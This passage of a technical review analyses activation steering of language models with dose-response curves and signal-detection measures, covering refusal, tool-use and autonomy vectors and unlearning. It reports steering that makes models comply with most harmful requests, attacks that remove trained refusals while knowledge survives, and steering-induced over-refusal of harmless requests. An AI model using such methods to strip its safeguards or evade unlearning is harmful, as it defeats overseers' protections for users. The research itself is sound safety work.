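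Silence also distorts the study's autonomy score, which counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything. An agent that does nothing therefore gets the highest score. At a strength of 2, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors raised this score by 1.29 standard deviations, more than the autonomy vector did (0.94). Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect one underlying disposition to act independently, but acknowledges that the measures overlap. The vectors' effects may look similar partly because several vectors made the agent stop asking questions.

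#### What failed to predict the pattern

Yap reports that probe accuracy, vector length, layer and autoencoder type did not predict which pattern a vector would produce. The best evidence is the comparison between the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors, which came from the same autoencoder at the same layer. Their probes were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), and the vectors had similar lengths (23.84 and 22.45). They pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and only the tool-use vector made the model act more. A probe can evidently find a direction that correlates with a trait but doesn't work well for changing it.

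The argument about length is weaker, because the size of the push alone could explain Yap's example. At a strength of 3, the autonomy vector, with a length of 10.58, still worked, while the deference vector, with a length of 28.54, caused a collapse. Strength multiplies length, so the deference push was 2.7 times as large. A better example is the tool-use vector, which left most runs working with a push 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, whereas the deference vector caused a collapse at 10.2 times. Even so, five vectors are too few to rule out any predictor in general.

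Bodin and colleagues avoid this confusion by giving all their vectors the same length. When they converted their doses into multiples of the original vectors, the dose needed to flip the typical harmful request ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 on Tülu-3-8B. Most of that spread came from differences in length, so an EC50 in those units would have made the longer vectors look more potent just because they were longer.

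The effect also depends on when the vector is applied. When Yap applied the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 only while the model was generating text, actions increased by 0.02 standard deviations. Applying it at the same strength while the model was processing the prompt as well increased them by 1.01. Someone who had tested only the first version would have drawn a flat curve and might have concluded that the vector did not influence behaviour.

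### Averages over prompts with different thresholds

Most of these curves are averages over many prompts. The dose at which the response flips (the threshold) can differ from prompt to prompt, just as the tipping point differed between blended images. The slope of the average then depends on how much the thresholds differ, not on how abruptly any one response changes.

Suppose ten prompts have thresholds of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6.

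| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flipped | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The average climbs gradually even though each prompt's response flips abruptly. A second model could produce the same curve if, for all ten prompts, the probability of flipping rose steadily with the dose, from 10% at a dose of 1 to 30% at a dose of 2 and so on. Adding more prompts of the same kinds would not distinguish the two models.

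Sampling each prompt repeatedly would distinguish the two models. At a dose of 3, with 20 samples per prompt, six prompts in the first model would flip every time and the other four never would. In the second model, each prompt would flip in about 12 of its 20 samples.

In one set of tests, Bodin and colleagues added the refusal vector, which makes a model refuse harmless requests, and looked for each prompt's threshold, the lowest dose that produced a coherent refusal. The table shows the median threshold for three benchmarks. OR-Bench and XSTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Alpaca contains ordinary requests.

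| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 4 | 6 |

This fits the softmax model. A request that looks harmful probably starts with a higher chance of refusal, so it needs less steering to be refused. Pooling the three benchmarks would give a more gradual curve than any one of them alone, and a different mixture of requests would change its slope even if the model and vector stayed the same.

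Differences in threshold can also make a vector look less effective than it is. When Bodin and colleagues chose the dose separately for each prompt, the vector made Tülu-3-8B comply coherently with 95% of harmful requests across two benchmarks. Using a dose of 6 for every prompt gave 79% on one benchmark and 73% on the other, because some prompts needed a larger dose, but larger doses made the responses to others degenerate. A curve averaged over prompts can therefore peak well below the rate the same vector reaches when the dose is chosen for each prompt.

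These individual thresholds are sharp partly because of the method. Bodin and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, so each prompt had only one response at each dose. Even if the probability of refusing had risen gradually, the recorded answer would have changed in a single step, much as a classifier creates a step when researchers blend image-model weights.

Jeong generated text the same way and found a similar jump in a single scenario, in which GPT-2 continued an aggressive text while the vector pushed it towards calm. When the strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, a separate emotion classifier's anger score fell from 0.945 to 0.041 and its joy score rose from 0.001 to 0.527. Jeong tested only five strengths, so the change may have been more gradual within that interval.

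#### Predicting a prompt's threshold

Gao and colleagues tried to find out why thresholds differ. For each concept, they took 50 questions and recorded the threshold for each, meaning the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in the answer. They also measured how the model's activations changed when they instructed it to express the concept. Questions with similar activation changes did not tend to have similar thresholds (the correlation was −0.034).

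They explain this geometrically: for any one question, part of the steering vector points along the change that the question needs, and the rest is at right angles to it. They argue that the right-angled part can help or hinder the concept, depending on which other concepts are involved, and that the measured change alone is not enough to tell which. In support of this, shrinking the right-angled part made the concept appear at higher strengths and delayed the point at which the text became corrupted.

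That experiment shows that the right-angled part affects the threshold. The missing correlation is weaker evidence for the geometry because it could have simpler explanations. In the softmax model, a prompt's threshold depends on how likely the concept was before steering, and this probability can differ greatly between two questions even when they require changes in the same direction. The thresholds may also be noisy, since each answer was at most 32 tokens long and a single stray word could count as the concept's first appearance. Comparing each question's threshold with the concept's probability in the unsteered answer would show how much of the variation in thresholds that probability explains.

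## Separating what a model can tell apart from how readily it acts

Most steering curves plot how often a model does one thing, such as complying with a request or calling a tool. If that rate falls, the model may have lost the ability to tell when the action is right, or it may still be able to tell but need stronger evidence before it acts. The first roughly corresponds to removal and the second to suppression. Researchers can separate them by also recording how often the model acts when it shouldn't.

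*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool only for requests that need one. Two open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely called a tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called one for most requests, including many that didn't need it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

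Signal detection theory, the subject of a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets, treats a decision as a comparison between evidence and a threshold. The evidence varies from case to case but is higher on average when a signal is present, and the observer responds whenever it exceeds the threshold. For a model deciding whether to call a tool, the signal is a request that needs one. The hit rate H is how often the model calls the tool for those requests, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it calls the tool for the others. Two measures follow:

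d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1, z(16%) ≈ −1 and z(2.3%) ≈ −2. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive c means the model is reluctant to act.

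Suppose a model starts with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and researchers try two edits on it. The last column assumes equal numbers of requests that need a tool and requests that don't.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| After edit A | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| After edit B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A curve that plots only hits would show the same fall for both edits. But edit A only raised the threshold, so lowering it again would restore the original performance. After edit B the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, so a lower threshold would add as many false alarms as hits. Accuracy fell in both cases, so it isn't a reliable sign of lost ability either.

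The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of case. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone changes the calculated d′.

### Measuring the decision to act

Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT from 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would be wise. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but unwise in a dangerously wet one. Both cases require the same knowledge about humidifiers, but the right answer differs.

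Each situation has a number v for how far it is from normal, and each tool shifts that number by between one and three steps in one direction. The evidence for using the tool is

ΔU = |v| − |v + shift|

which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation. For a person who is very hot (v = 2), an ice bath with a shift of −2 gives ΔU = 2, while a blanket with a shift of +1 gives ΔU = −1. Language models annotated what each tool does, and a fixed rule then worked out the answers.

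The researchers fitted each model's rate of Yes answers with a logistic curve, logistic[a(ΔU − τ)]. The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the level of evidence at which the curve reaches 50%, similar to an EC50 but with evidence in place of dose. Without step-by-step reasoning, 21 of the 44 open models tested had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those were conservative (τ above zero).

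The logistic curve describes these models' behavior poorly, though. The typical model said Yes to about 15% of harmful actions and 47% of helpful ones, and no model reliably said Yes more often when the benefit was larger. In nine of the 21 models, the rate never reached 50%, so their τ is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore use only τ's sign and rank among models.

### Two curves against steering strength

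Dong and colleagues found a steering vector by training a linear probe to predict a model's own Yes or No answers on FLIPACT from its last-token activations at a layer 60% of the way through the model. They did not use the correct answers in training. They then added the probe's direction to the activations at that layer while the model answered 600 When2Call requests, half of which needed a tool.

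They measured c and d′ at each steering strength, then chose the strength with the lowest c among those that kept d′ within 25% of its unsteered value. The table compares each model with and without steering at that strength.

| Model | Tool calls | Criterion c | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 |
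| gemma-2-9b | 24% → 29% | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% → 55% | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

The rule for choosing a strength guarantees that d′ looks fairly stable in these results, so the findings are that such strengths exist and that c changes at those strengths. The 25% tolerance is generous, since it would count a fall in d′ from 2 to 1.5 as stable.

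The accuracy figures suggest that some sensitivity was lost. With equal numbers of the two kinds of request and equal spreads, accuracy is highest when c is zero. In Mistral-Small-24B, c moved closer to zero, so a change in criterion alone should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. In phi-4, c moved by only 0.03, which should have lowered accuracy by well under one point, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points. In a later experiment, where the steering strength was chosen from 50 examples, Mistral-Small-24B's d′ fell by 17% on the same benchmark.

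Choosing the steering strength and measuring c on the same 600 requests could also have exaggerated the shifts. Dong and colleagues checked this by choosing the strength on one random half and measuring c on the other, 20 times over. Four of the five shifts stayed within 0.02 of their original values, but the phi-4 shift was not reliable. The study's clearest evidence that steering can move the criterion alone comes from a held-out half of FLIPACT, where steering lowered c from 0.75 to 0.42 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.57 to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-27B. Sensitivity changed by no more than 0.03, and accuracy rose by 2.6 and 1.6 points.

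#### Where the separation failed

Dong and colleagues tested eleven more models on When2Call. For one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, no strength kept d′ within the 25% limit. Of all sixteen models, eleven moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed all the further checks. In those four, c fell steadily with strength, moved at least three times as far as under control vectors of the same length, and kept at least half of its shift after they removed directions linked to refusal, flattery and general engagement. Qwen3.5-27B failed the comparison with control vectors, one of which moved c about five times as far.

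Results on four other benchmarks also depended on the model. On all four, the vector moved Qwen3-8B significantly towards acting. It did the same for Mistral-Small-24B on two, but no vector strength kept d′ stable on the other two. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shift was significant on only one. A separation found for one model and task therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Moving the criterion in the weights

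Switching off a steering vector restores the original model, so Dong and colleagues also tried to make the change permanent. They trained four models to copy the answer probabilities of their own steered versions on half of FLIPACT, then tested them on the other half. In Qwen3.5-9B, τ fell from 1.88 to 0.86 while the slope a went from 0.75 to 0.73. In gemma-3-12b, τ fell from 2.17 to 0.30 while the slope went from 0.36 to 0.35. A statistical test ruled out a change in sensitivity larger than 0.12 for these two models but was inconclusive for the other two, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

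An edit to the weights can therefore change how readily a model acts with little effect on what it can tell apart. However, these edits made the models readier to act, and a suppressive edit would make them less ready. The study's one hint about suppression comes from gemma-3-12b, which either answered only No or had a criterion too extreme to measure when the researchers reversed the vector. The model was already conservative before the edit, so there was little room to push it further.

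Part of the shift was a preference for the word "Yes". Gemma-3-12b became 9 percentage points more willing to act under the original wording, but 11 points less willing when the researchers reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. To see whether anything else had changed, they trained comparison models to copy versions that only favoured "Yes". On two benchmarks without Yes/No answers, the models trained on steered copies moved further towards acting than the comparison models. The difference was small, but it suggests the vector carried more than a preference for "Yes".

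#### When d′ changes but sensitivity doesn't

Dong and colleagues also measured AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model should act scores higher than one where it shouldn't, with scores taken from the model's answer probabilities. After training, AUC changed by less than 0.02 for all four models on all five benchmarks where the researchers could calculate it.

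d′ and AUC diverged most for Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, where the task is to judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. d′ rose by 0.72, an apparently large gain, but AUC fell by 0.012. Unequal spreads explain most of the gap. For this model, z(H) rose by about 1.42 for each increase of 1 in z(F). Lowering c by the observed 1.99 would then raise z(F) by 1.64 and z(H) by 2.34, so d′ would rise by about 0.7 even if the evidence didn't change.

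By the same calculation, an edit that raised the threshold by that amount would lower d′ by 0.7. This could look like partial removal even though the model could still rank the cases as well as before.

### What a fall in sensitivity can mean

A stable d′ is evidence of suppression, because the model can still tell the cases apart. A fall in d′ is harder to interpret. In one control, Dong and colleagues added a random vector to Qwen3-8B and increased its strength until the model answered No to every question. Its d′ was then 0, although the weights were unchanged. Incoherent output at high steering strengths can also lower d′, because the researchers count a reply with no recognisable answer as a decision not to act.

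*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) shows that d′ means little when the response disappears. Zhou asked a vision-language model to identify unsafe buildings from photographs taken after earthquakes. The test set had 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others. Adding a vector associated with fear raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. The criterion fell by 1.515, but d′ also fell, from 1.521 to 1.028.

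Subtracting the vector stopped the model from flagging any building. With no hits and no false alarms, z is infinite, so Zhou adds half a case to each count. The rates become 0.5/38 and 0.5/29, which give a d′ of about −0.1. The apparent loss of 1.6 therefore comes from the correction and the sizes of the two groups, and is not evidence of whether the model could still recognise a damaged building.

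Even the smaller fall in d′ is uncertain. The unsteered model had no false alarms among 28 buildings. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, that would still happen about a quarter of the time, and its d′ would have been about 1.0, much the same as after steering.

Sensitivity can also fall because the information is still present but no longer reaches the answers researchers measure. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used RMU to make Qwen models unlearn geography facts. When the edit targeted a late layer, the models' accuracy at ranking the correct completion fell to 47–60%. But when the researchers asked about each candidate in turn and compared the probabilities of Yes, the true answer ranked first every time. A d′ computed from the completions alone could have suggested that much of the knowledge was gone. The edits also damaged other abilities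 more than the researchers' limits allowed, so a model can suffer general damage and still keep the knowledge an edit was meant to remove.

### Refusal and unlearning

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same two measures to refusal in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models with three levels of detail in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

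These levels form a small dose-response experiment. As the instructions became more specific, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 and then 0.36, so the models refused more readily. Sensitivity (d′) stayed almost flat, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. A reader who saw only a plot of correct refusals could have concluded that more detailed prompts helped models recognise harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that even d′ doesn't measure that ability directly, because a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

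*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses d′ and c to test whether AI agents differ in how well they can tell when they should act, or only in how readily they act. Agents from different developers differed most clearly in their threshold for acting.

No one seems to have plotted d′ and c against the strength of an unlearning edit. None of the models in Dong and colleagues' study had unlearned anything. The closest work on unlearning uses forced choices, so refusals can't mask retained knowledge. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on pictures and text about fictional people. A model steered to refuse questions about those people still chose the correct answer 45.8% of the time when it had to pick one of four options. Chance was 25%, so the steering had left at least some of the knowledge accessible.

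Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method reduced this to 15.8%. A score below chance can be a sign of hidden knowledge, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must have some information about it. They therefore checked where the model ranked the correct answer among the four options. It was spread across all the ranks, and the best rule for picking an answer from the ranking scored 30%, not significantly above chance, which supports removal. But on a separate test set that also measured forgetting, the edited model still answered 40% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 61% before the edit.

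An unlearning sweep could combine these designs by asking the model to judge true and false statements about the target at each edit strength. Accepting a true statement would count as a hit, and accepting a false one would count as a false alarm. Researchers would need several question formats and the usual controls, especially a model that never learned the target, because false statements can be easy to spot without knowing the subject.

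Such a test would measure recognition, which can survive the loss of recall. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about fictional film directors, then removed the refusal with an attack. The attacked models named the right director at most 46% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. Yet they still ranked the right name first among four at least 94% of the time. The two tests used different questions, and the researchers had selected attacks that preserved recognition, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a stable d′ for recognising a fact doesn't guarantee that the model can still recall it.

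## The same steering vector in chat and in an agent

Developers usually tune a steering vector on single chat questions, but many steered models work as agents, which call tools over several turns. Dong and colleagues found that a vector could shift a model on one benchmark and not on another, so a coefficient chosen in chat may not suit an agent. If the vector does less in the agent, it may have lost efficacy, so that no dose gives the full effect, or only potency, so that a larger dose does. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tried to separate the two by measuring whole dose-response curves in both settings. This is probably the closest use of pharmacological measures on language models so far. The comparison doesn't test suppression against removal, because the model has the same weights in both settings.

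### The two settings

Pinto studied vectors that, like those of Bodin and colleagues, steer a model towards or away from refusal. The study covers eight combinations of model and direction across six open models, with about 200 requests each.

In the chat setting, the model received a request and a short system prompt. In the agent setting, it received the same request in the ReAct format, which alternates written thoughts, tool calls and the tools' results. The tools were dummies that always returned the same values. The ReAct instructions made the prompt three to five times as long.

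Pinto discarded incoherent responses and fitted a four-parameter logistic curve to the rest. This is the Hill equation with its bottom, top, midpoint and slope free. The EC50 shift is the agent's midpoint minus the chat midpoint. For comparison, Pinto steered with at least five random vectors of the same length at every dose.

### Why a ratio of effects misleads

An earlier study by Pinto summarised each model with one number, the vector's effect in the agent divided by its effect in chat. The ratio was 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B, so the vector's effect seemed to be stronger in the agent for some models and weaker for others.

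The trouble is that this ratio changes with dose even when potency is the only difference. Suppose both curves follow the Hill equation from zero to the same ceiling with the same slope n, and differ only in their midpoints. Then

effect ratio at dose a = (m_chatⁿ + aⁿ) / (m_agentⁿ + aⁿ)

where m is the midpoint in each setting. At very low doses the ratio approaches (m_chat/m_agent)ⁿ, and at very high doses it approaches 1. The following table uses Pinto's midpoints for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent, with a made-up slope of 8.

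| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 56% | 22% | 0.39 |
| 6 | 85% | 55% | 0.65 |
| 9 | 99% | 97% | 0.98 |

Someone who tested only a dose of 4 would conclude that the vector loses three quarters of its effect in an agent, but at a dose of 9 it would seem to transfer almost perfectly from chat.

Llama's real ratios varied even more, from 0.067 to 1.108. A pure shift to the right can't take the ratio above 1, so the curves must also differ in some other way. But the 1.108 came from the highest dose, which was above 9, the dose at which the gap between the two settings was no larger than under random vectors, so it may be weak evidence about the vector.

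In each of the other four combinations that Pinto analysed this way, the vector was also stronger in the agent at one dose and weaker at another. For making Qwen2.5-7B refuse, the ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.835. The earlier study tested the same model on requests it never refused without steering. At a coefficient of 24, it refused 25% of them in chat and 92% in the agent. At 32, the rates were 73% and 97%, so the ratio fell from 3.7 to 1.3.

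Opposite shifts can also give nearly the same ratio. Llama needed a larger dose in the agent and Qwen2.5-7B a smaller one, but their ratios were 1.00 at a dose of 9 and 1.04 at a dose of 53, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both doses are well past the midpoints, and any two curves near the same ceiling have a ratio close to 1. A single ratio can therefore fail to show the direction of a shift, though Pinto found such an overlap in only 9 of the 80 pairs compared.

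### Shifts in the midpoint

The table shows the EC50s for six of the eight combinations. Pinto excluded the other two because their midpoints were not safely below the dose at which real and random vectors became hard to tell apart.

| Model | Vector's direction | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
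| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

The vector was usually more potent in the agent than in chat. Only Llama clearly needed a larger dose in the agent, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no detectable shift. Raw shifts aren't comparable between models because the coefficients are on different scales. Gemma's shift of −886 is about 70 times Qwen2.5-7B's −12.4 for the same direction, yet in both models the agent needed a little over 60% of the chat dose.

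The two rows for Qwen2.5-7B are the most informative. In the softmax model described earlier, the dose a prompt needs depends on how likely the response was to begin with and on how far each unit of steering moves its log-odds. If the ReAct format had only made the model more inclined to refuse, the model would have needed less steering to refuse and more to comply. Both doses fell, so each unit of steering probably had a larger effect. This fits Pinto's earlier study, in which a unit of steering moved the log-odds of refusal about 1.6 times as far in the agent as in chat, for both directions. However, the tests of the two directions used different requests, and the format may have changed the initial odds of refusal differently for each set.

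The comparison has a flaw, because the chat system prompt included an instruction that encouraged compliance and the agent prompt did not. Without that instruction, it should be harder to stop a model refusing, but in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B it was easier in the agent, so the difference in prompts probably doesn't explain the result for those two models.

Something else about the agent setting must be responsible, and the earlier study suggests it is the format. When Pinto built up the agent prompt for Qwen2.5-7B one part at a time, adding the ReAct instructions accounted for essentially all of the change in the effect ratio. The agent's role description, the tool descriptions and the tool results made no clear difference. Steering only before the first tool result produced 42.0 of the full 47.5-point effect, and steering only afterwards produced none. These experiments measured effect ratios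 at single doses, so the sizes would probably differ at other doses. Pinto has since traced the EC50 shift in a Gemma model to the addition of the ReAct instructions as well.

Pinto also considered two more mundane explanations. The agent prompt is longer, so the vector acts at more positions, but matching the positions left most of the shift in place. Larger activations in the agent could also dilute a vector of fixed length, but that would move every model's EC50 in the same direction, and Llama's went the other way. The argument against dilution therefore depends heavily on one model.

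### Sideways or up and down

To test whether the agent changes potency or efficacy, Pinto compared two fits with the same number of free parameters. One allowed the agent curve to differ from the chat curve only along the dose axis, and the other only in height. The horizontal fit was better in all five combinations tested, and in four of the five when Pinto left out the doses above the validity limit. Gemma-3-12B was added to the study after Pinto had decided on this analysis.

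The agent curves differ from the chat curves in slope as well as position. For Llama, the shift was 1.25 at the dose giving 10% of the effect and 0.78 at the dose giving 90%, so the agent curve was steeper. In three of the five combinations, the shifts at the 25% and 75% levels differed significantly. A single EC50 shift leaves out this change in slope.

The height of the curves is harder to interpret because refusal can't fall below 0%, so two vectors of very different efficacy could both reach that floor. The fitted limits in the two settings differed by at most 0.013, but that doesn't establish equal efficacy. In the earlier study, the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B refused 72% of harmful requests in chat and 61% in the agent, so reaching the same floor takes a larger reduction in chat. In OLMo-2-7B the floors were also identical, but a separate measure of how much effect the vector could deliver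 differed by 0.178 between the settings. Methacholine raised the same problem in pharmacology by producing a full calcium response despite its weaker effect at the receptor.

A shared limit also favors the horizontal account. Changing a curve's height changes its end point, so the vertical account fits badly whenever both curves finish at the same level. The test is good evidence that refusal changes at a different dose in an agent than in chat, but it can't rule out a difference in efficacy that would appear on a scale with a wider range.

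### How a collapse became the largest shift

One of the excluded combinations shows that a fit can be badly wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal, the fitted EC50 was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent. The shift of +20.4, with a confidence interval from 18.9 to 21.8, would have been by far the largest increase in the study relative to the chat dose.

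The agent's refusal response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then dropped to −0.005 at 43. It crossed the halfway level twice, once when the steering took effect and again when the output became incoherent. A logistic curve can only rise or fall, not both, and the fitting program returned a falling curve with its midpoint in the incoherent range. Pinto instead compared the doses at which the response first crossed halfway in each setting and found a shift of −3.6. The vector was probably more potent in the agent than in chat, but the logistic fit made it seem less than half as potent.

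The way the program handled the last point made this worse. At a dose of 43, only 2 of the agent's 200 responses passed the coherence check, and none did in chat. The program couldn't calculate an uncertainty for the agent's point, so it assigned the smallest uncertainty allowed, which gave a point based on two responses as much weight as the most precise points on the curve. The confidence interval stayed narrow, presumably because resampling the same requests usually reproduced the same mistake. Even one of the combinations that Pinto kept had a dose at which only 8 requests gave usable responses in both settings.

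Toxic drugs cause a similar problem in laboratory experiments. *Study of key residues in MERS-CoV and SARS-CoV-2 main proteases* found that some antiviral drugs became toxic at high concentrations, which made the measured signal fall after its plateau. The study fixed the slope of its fitted curves to keep them from becoming unrealistically steep, although the half-maximal doses had mostly been unaffected. Requiring a rising curve would also have prevented OLMo's reversal, but the collapsed point would still have affected the fit.

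A change too small to see on a plot can distort a fitted curve. In an example from *Robust and Efficient Assessment of Potency (REAP) as a quantitative tool*, changing the lowest response from 0.005 to 0.000001 moved the estimated half-maximal dose to one that actually affected 70% of cells. The standard method in that example fits a straight line to the log-odds of the response, and the change moved the lowest point's log-odds from −5.3 to −13.8. A fitting method designed to resist extreme values stayed almost exactly on the true curve.

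#### The direction is firmer than the size

The choice of curve affects the estimated size of the EC50 shift even without a collapse. When Pinto refitted the same responses with five mathematical functions, the size varied by a factor of up to 2.99. The four-parameter logistic fitted best in only one of the five combinations. The shift had the same direction in all 25 fits, so Pinto defends only the direction.

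For Llama, even the direction of the shift is less certain than it appears in the table. The interval ran from 0.78 to 1.27 when the fit used every dose, but included zero when Pinto left out doses of 9 and above. Llama is the only model with a clear increase, so the finding that agents sometimes need a larger dose depends on one model and on which of its doses are included.

### A forecast that failed

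If developers could predict the shift, they wouldn't need to repeat the sweep in every setting. Pinto tried to forecast it from the steered model's predicted next tokens, without generating any responses. He tested the forecast on four model families, each time leaving out the one to be predicted. The average error was 0.28, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average shift.

That success was fragile. All four shifts were negative, so a rule that always guessed "negative" would have got every direction right. The low error also depended on one choice in the calculation, and every alternative that Pinto considered defensible did worse than guessing the average. Pinto then committed to a forecast for a new model before running its sweep, and the forecast failed both tests set in advance. For now, anyone who wants to know the right dose in an agent has to measure it in the agent.

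### What a usable sweep needs

The doses need to cover the part of the range where the response changes. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a chapter of a US laboratory handbook, recommends at least one tested dose on each side of any reported half-maximal dose. If the estimate falls outside the tested range, the laboratory should report it only as below the lowest dose or above the highest. Pinto is stricter and requires at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and include the midpoint in both settings. Only one of 25 pairs of chat and agent curves in the earlier study's data met that rule.

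Even a wide sweep can miss the transition if its doses are in the wrong places. One of those earlier sweeps tested Llama at doses of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32. Refusal was 72% at 4 and 0% at all the others, so the whole drop happened between 4 and 8, where there were no measurements. Adding a dose of 64 would not have helped. For the newer sweeps, Pinto first ran a small trial in chat to find the transition, then placed the doses around it.

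Doses on the plateaus matter as well, because a fit extrapolates the height of any plateau the data don't reach. In one of the Assay Guidance Manual's examples, the fitted top of a binding curve was 128%, when it should have been 100%. Fixing the top at 100% more than doubled the estimated half-maximal dose (EC50). With language models, the output can break down before the dose reaches the upper plateau, in which case researchers should report a lower limit for the EC50 rather than a fitted value.

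Dose-response curves also need a measure of coherence at every dose. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports how many of 313 responses from a steered Qwen3.5-27B were both harmful and coherent. At a strength of 1, all 313 were coherent but only one was harmful. Only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3 and only 4 at a strength of 5, so few could count, however harmful the rest were.

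Coherence can decline well before it collapses. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes steering a model's prose between calm and stormy weather at sea. The writing was already less coherent at the most effective steering strengths. Moving from calm to storm was also easier than the reverse, so each direction needs its own sweep. Pinto's chat results for Qwen2.5-7B support the same conclusion, with EC50s of 33.0 and 17.0 for the two directions.

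One way to compare steering vectors fairly is to choose each dose by its side effects. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets a target level of coherence, finds the coefficient that brings each steering method closest to it, and compares how strongly the methods produce the intended trait at those coefficients. The search repeatedly halves the range of coefficients, so it works only if coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises. This comparison is a good way to choose a method, but it can't separate potency from efficacy because it gives only one point on each dose-response curve.

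The sweep needs to include random vectors of the same length as the steering vector at every dose. In Bodin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the random vector produced no degenerate responses until the highest dose. Pinto had planned to drop any combination whose vector didn't outperform the random ones in chat, but the code never applied that rule. Applying it afterwards would have removed only one combination, which had no clear shift.

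Finally, researchers should check every fitted midpoint against the data directly, by finding the two neighbouring doses between which the response crosses halfway and interpolating between them. The two numbers can legitimately differ because the interpolated crossing is usually taken at a response of 50%, which may not be halfway between the curve's top and bottom. OLMo's response in the agent had risen almost to 100%, so the two should have nearly agreed, and the 24-unit gap between the two estimates of the shift was a clear warning. Where a response crosses halfway more than once, researchers should report each crossing and the share of coherent responses there.
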